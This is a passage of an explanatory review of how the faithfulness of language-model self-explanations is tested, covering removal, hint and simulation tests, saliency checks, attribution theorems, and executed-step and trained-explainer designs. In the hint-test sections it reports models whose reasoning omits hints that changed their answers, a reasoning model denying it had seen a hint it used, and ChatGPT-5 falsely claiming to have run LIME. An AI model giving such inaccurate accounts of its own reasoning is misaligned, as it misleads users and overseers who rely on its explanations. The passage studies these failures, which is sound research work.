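A *removal test* deletes the evidence that an explanation cites. Suppose a model compares shop records for a "Nikon D850" and a "Nikon D750" and answers that they describe different cameras. The explanation scores each word's importance, perhaps 0.8 for "D850" and 0.1 for "Full-frame". Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, delete the top-scoring 10% of each pair's words, ask the model again, and continue in steps up to 90%. They then plot the model's F1 score against the share of words deleted. If the cited words matter, F1 falls early and the area under the curve is small.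 The sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures for selected words follow the same logic. But a record with half its words missing looks unlike normal data, so the model may react to the damage rather than to the loss of evidence.

Testers can check written reasoning by deleting it and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the text. Lanham and colleagues found that faithfulness by this measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) re-examines this result with other families of models. The measure is hard to separate from ability, because a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning will give the same answer without it.

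A *hint test* checks whether a model's explanation mentions a known influence on its answer. The tester asks the hamburger question normally, and the model answers "have fun". The tester then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "indigestion". If the model switches to "indigestion", the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a complete explanation should mention it. The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the hint.

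A *simulation test* measures simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a second model, the predictor, how a first model had judged one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The predictor then guessed the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

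$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. A negative score means the predictor is right less often with the explanation than without it.

Language models can also answer the same input differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests therefore do not suit self-explanations, because a single run cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by asking two models the same questions many times. A perfect predictor could have scored at most 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual scores were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

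### Where post hoc methods fail

A post hoc method can produce a convincing picture that has little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting near the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the highlighted pixels should change. They did change for plain gradients, but guided backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures, gave nearly the same maps after the upper layers became random because it was mostly tracing edges in the photograph.

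Other failures are mathematical. Many attribution methods, including those that use Shapley values, are *complete*, meaning that the features' attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline input. For example, a lending model whose only feature is debt as a share of income might give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.4 for an applicant whose debt is 40% of income. A complete method must attribute 0.4 to debt. But at 40%, the score could be rising or falling as debt increases, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether paying off some debt would help.

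Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For reasonably flexible classes of model, attribution methods that are complete and linear (the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of their credits) can do no better than guessing at questions like the applicant's. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly to answer that question. For the applicant, this would mean running the model with a lower debt.

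Post hoc methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Camburu shows that a single prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of input features, and that two popular classes of method are designed to find different ones. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains "good" or "great", and a review contains both. A method that finds the smallest sufficient set of words can return "good" alone, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Neither output shows that either word alone is enough.

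### What written explanations leave out

Free-text explanations have different weaknesses, including inconsistency. Camburu built a search for inputs that make a self-explaining model contradict itself, for example by generating "There is a dog in the image" and then the opposite about the same image. The search found a significant number of contradictions on e-SNLI. Each one means that either the explanations are unfaithful or the model's reasoning is faulty.

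Hint tests have found the same problem in chain of thought. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 biased prompts in which either the correct answer to every example question was option A or the user suggested an answer. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 points, and the option-A pattern had a smaller effect. The written reasoning supported the wrong option and almost never mentioned the bias.

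Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate candour. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a reasoning model used a hint while denying it had seen one.

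Young then ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models and 498 questions. These models generally mentioned the hints more often, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint: it was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone.

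A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking blocks but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The best and worst models differ by much more than this, but small differences between models may not be real.

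### Is an omission unfaithful?

An explanation can be correct but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse this incompleteness with unfaithfulness. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. Among other tests of these omissions, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so in those cases the model had been using the reasoning.

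They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

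To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning the model had written in response to it. Reasoning written in response to the professor's hint made the hinted answer more likely in all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer and was not merely a justification added afterward.

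Taking more samples from a model also made it more likely that at least one would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, that chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B after 16 samples, but it stayed below 50% for the other two models. More samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. The language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other tests on texts that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

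Their argument corrects the overstated claim that omitting a hint proves the rest of the reasoning false. But it helps readers less, because reasoning can be part of the model's computation and still omit the reason they most need to know. A loan applicant who reads one explanation gains nothing from the fact that another of 16 samples would have mentioned the deciding factor.

### What self-explanations reveal about behaviour

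Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because stronger models are less likely to follow the hint. Mayne and colleagues designed their simulation test partly to avoid this problem. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level.

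Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The average share was highest for predicting diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into a wrong answer.

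An explanation might help only because it describes how any sensible model would judge the case. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanation | Score with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
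| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by a statistically significant margin. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitute explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what a predictor learns from a self-explanation is therefore a reasonable account of the task, and only a small part is specific to the model that wrote it.

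### Direct comparisons

Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with post hoc explanations on *entity resolution*, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model gave an answer, a score for every feature and a *counterfactual*, a changed pair of records that should reverse the answer. The post hoc methods CERTA, LEMON and MINUN instead repeatedly altered the records and observed the model's responses.

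| Measure | Models' own explanations | Post hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area under removal curve, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Area under removal curve, single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that reversed the answer, whole fields | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The post hoc methods were significantly better in every pairwise comparison, but the test favours them. CERTA finds its counterfactuals by changing a record until the answer flips, so its perfect score on the last measure follows from its design. Its feature scores also come from the same kind of alteration that the removal test uses. The models had to predict the results of such experiments without running any.

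Their guesses were also unstable, as two of the three models often ranked the same features quite differently when the researchers changed the prompt. The researchers then asked each model how it had calculated its scores, collecting 20 replies from each. Most of ChatGPT-5's replies claimed that it had run LIME and quoted the formula, although some called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run LIME. Llama's explanations varied from record to record.

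A self-explanation takes no more computation than a single prediction, while a post hoc method needs a new prediction for every altered record. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called ELLMER. It asks the model for explanations with three different prompts, keeps the features that most often rank near the top, and lets a post hoc method alter only those. The hybrids came close to the full post hoc methods, which kept a small but significant lead. The models' explanations were too unreliable to use alone but good enough to narrow the post hoc search. The paper puts the reduction in tokens at up to tenfold in its summary but at ten- to a hundredfold in its results.

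Written reasoning was more useful than post hoc explanations for predicting a model's answers in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The post hoc explanations came from MExGen, which alters parts of the passage to find which ones affect the answer. A template turned its output into a sentence. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

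| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Post hoc, most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Post hoc, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Post hoc, most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The form of an explanation mattered more than whether it was built in or post hoc. A whole sentence from the passage helped a lot, a single word did not, and more fluent wording removed most of the benefit. Justifications written after the answer were far less useful than reasoning written before it.

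Written reasoning did best on this test partly because it contains information about the passage, which helps predict the answer. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine opened, and according to the reasoning given to the predictor, the passage does not mention that office. This almost gives away the model's answer, which was that the question could not be answered. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. So most of the information was about the passage, just as most of it was about the task in Mayne and colleagues' experiment.

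The two comparisons therefore do not conflict. To find out which fields of a record decided an answer, a user should change the fields and see whether the answer changes, as post hoc methods do. The model's written reasoning may be more useful for predicting its answers to related questions, even if another model's reasoning would help almost as much.

### Explanations made of executed steps

A system can avoid much of the problem by using the steps shown in its explanation to compute the answer. Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, built Plan-of-SQLs, which answers questions about tables. To check whether a football team kept its opponents scoreless in four games, a language model first writes a plan to select the rows where the opponents' points are 0, count them, and compare the count with 4. The model then translates each step into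 a short command in SQL, a database language, and a database program runs the commands in order. The explanation shows the steps and highlights the cells each one used.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this with retrospective self-explanation, in which a language model answers first and then describes how it reached the answer. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on TabFact, a set of statements to check against tables. In the *verification* task, the judge decided whether the system's answer was correct.

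| Explanation | Judge predicts the system's answer | Judge verifies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-of-SQLs | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Retrospective self-explanation | 66.0% | 68.0% |
| One long SQL command | 65.7% | 55.4% |

The last row shows that faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful for verification. A single SQL command is also exactly what the program executed, but it was less useful than a retrospective explanation in ordinary language. In a separate test, letting a language model transform the tables instead of running SQL lowered verification accuracy from 76.7% to 64.2%.

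Nguyen and colleagues describe their explanations as completely faithful. The explanations are faithful to the executed steps, but they do not show why the language model chose that plan. When a command fails, the system uses a direct answer from the language model instead, which happened for 3% of the statements in TabFact and 14% of the questions in WikiTQ, a harder dataset.

With GPT-3.5, the design was more accurate on TabFact than direct answering, scoring 78.3% compared with 70.5%. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 82.7% on TabFact, about two points below the best of three systems that mix programs with a language model's own judgement, and on WikiTQ it scored slightly higher than all three.

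### Training a model to explain its own computations

A model's explanations might improve if it trained on the results of experiments on itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first used existing interpretability methods to collect facts about a fixed target model. They then trained an explainer, which could be a copy of the target or a different model, to predict these facts in words. There were three kinds:

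- What an internal feature represents. The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and describes the inputs that activate it, such as "city names".
- What happens when an experimenter changes an activation. While the target completes "Paris is the capital of", the experimenter inserts an activation from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
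- Which parts of the input matter. The explainer predicts whether the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without the hint in the prompt, and what the new answer would be.

The last task directly addresses the failure that hint tests expose. The table shows how often an explainer's prediction about Qwen3-8B was entirely correct.

| Explainer | Changed activation | Removed hint |
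|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training accounted for most of the improvement, but the copy of the target also clearly outperformed the other model and needed less data. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own features, 0.8% of the training data was enough to reach 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure.

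The advantage seems to come from the explainer having activations similar to the target's, rather than from being the same model. Similarity apparently makes the target's activations easier to read. On descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 74.1.

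This method has features of both built-in and post hoc explanation. A trained copy of the model explains the original in ordinary language and in a single pass, but post hoc experiments supply both the facts it learns and the standard for judging its explanations. Li and colleagues train only the copy and keep the original model fixed, so the original's accuracy cannot change. They acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. Strictly, it is a post hoc method. If a developer also used the copy to answer questions, its accuracy would need a new comparison with the original's.

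The approach has the same limits as the experiments that supply its training data. The explainer can also be wrong about any particular case, and Li and colleagues advise checking its statements against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Do explanations help people decide?

Most of these tests use language models as judges, which are cheaper than people but may read explanations differently. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 32 computer science students, who saw a table, a question and an explanation and predicted the system's answer. They were right 93.0% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and between 83.7% and 86.5% with three other methods. The students chose which method to use, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. No group worked without an explanation or saw a retrospective one.

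Predicting an answer is also different from knowing whether to trust it. The verification task is closer to a real decision, but only language models performed it. Even with Plan-of-SQLs explanations, GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether an answer was right 76.7% of the time, while the system was right on 78% to 83% of TabFact statements, depending on its language model. Accepting every answer would probably have worked at least as well.

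In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues had participants work on three datasets with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. With its help, they did better than either they or the AI did alone, but adding explanations did not improve the results. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.
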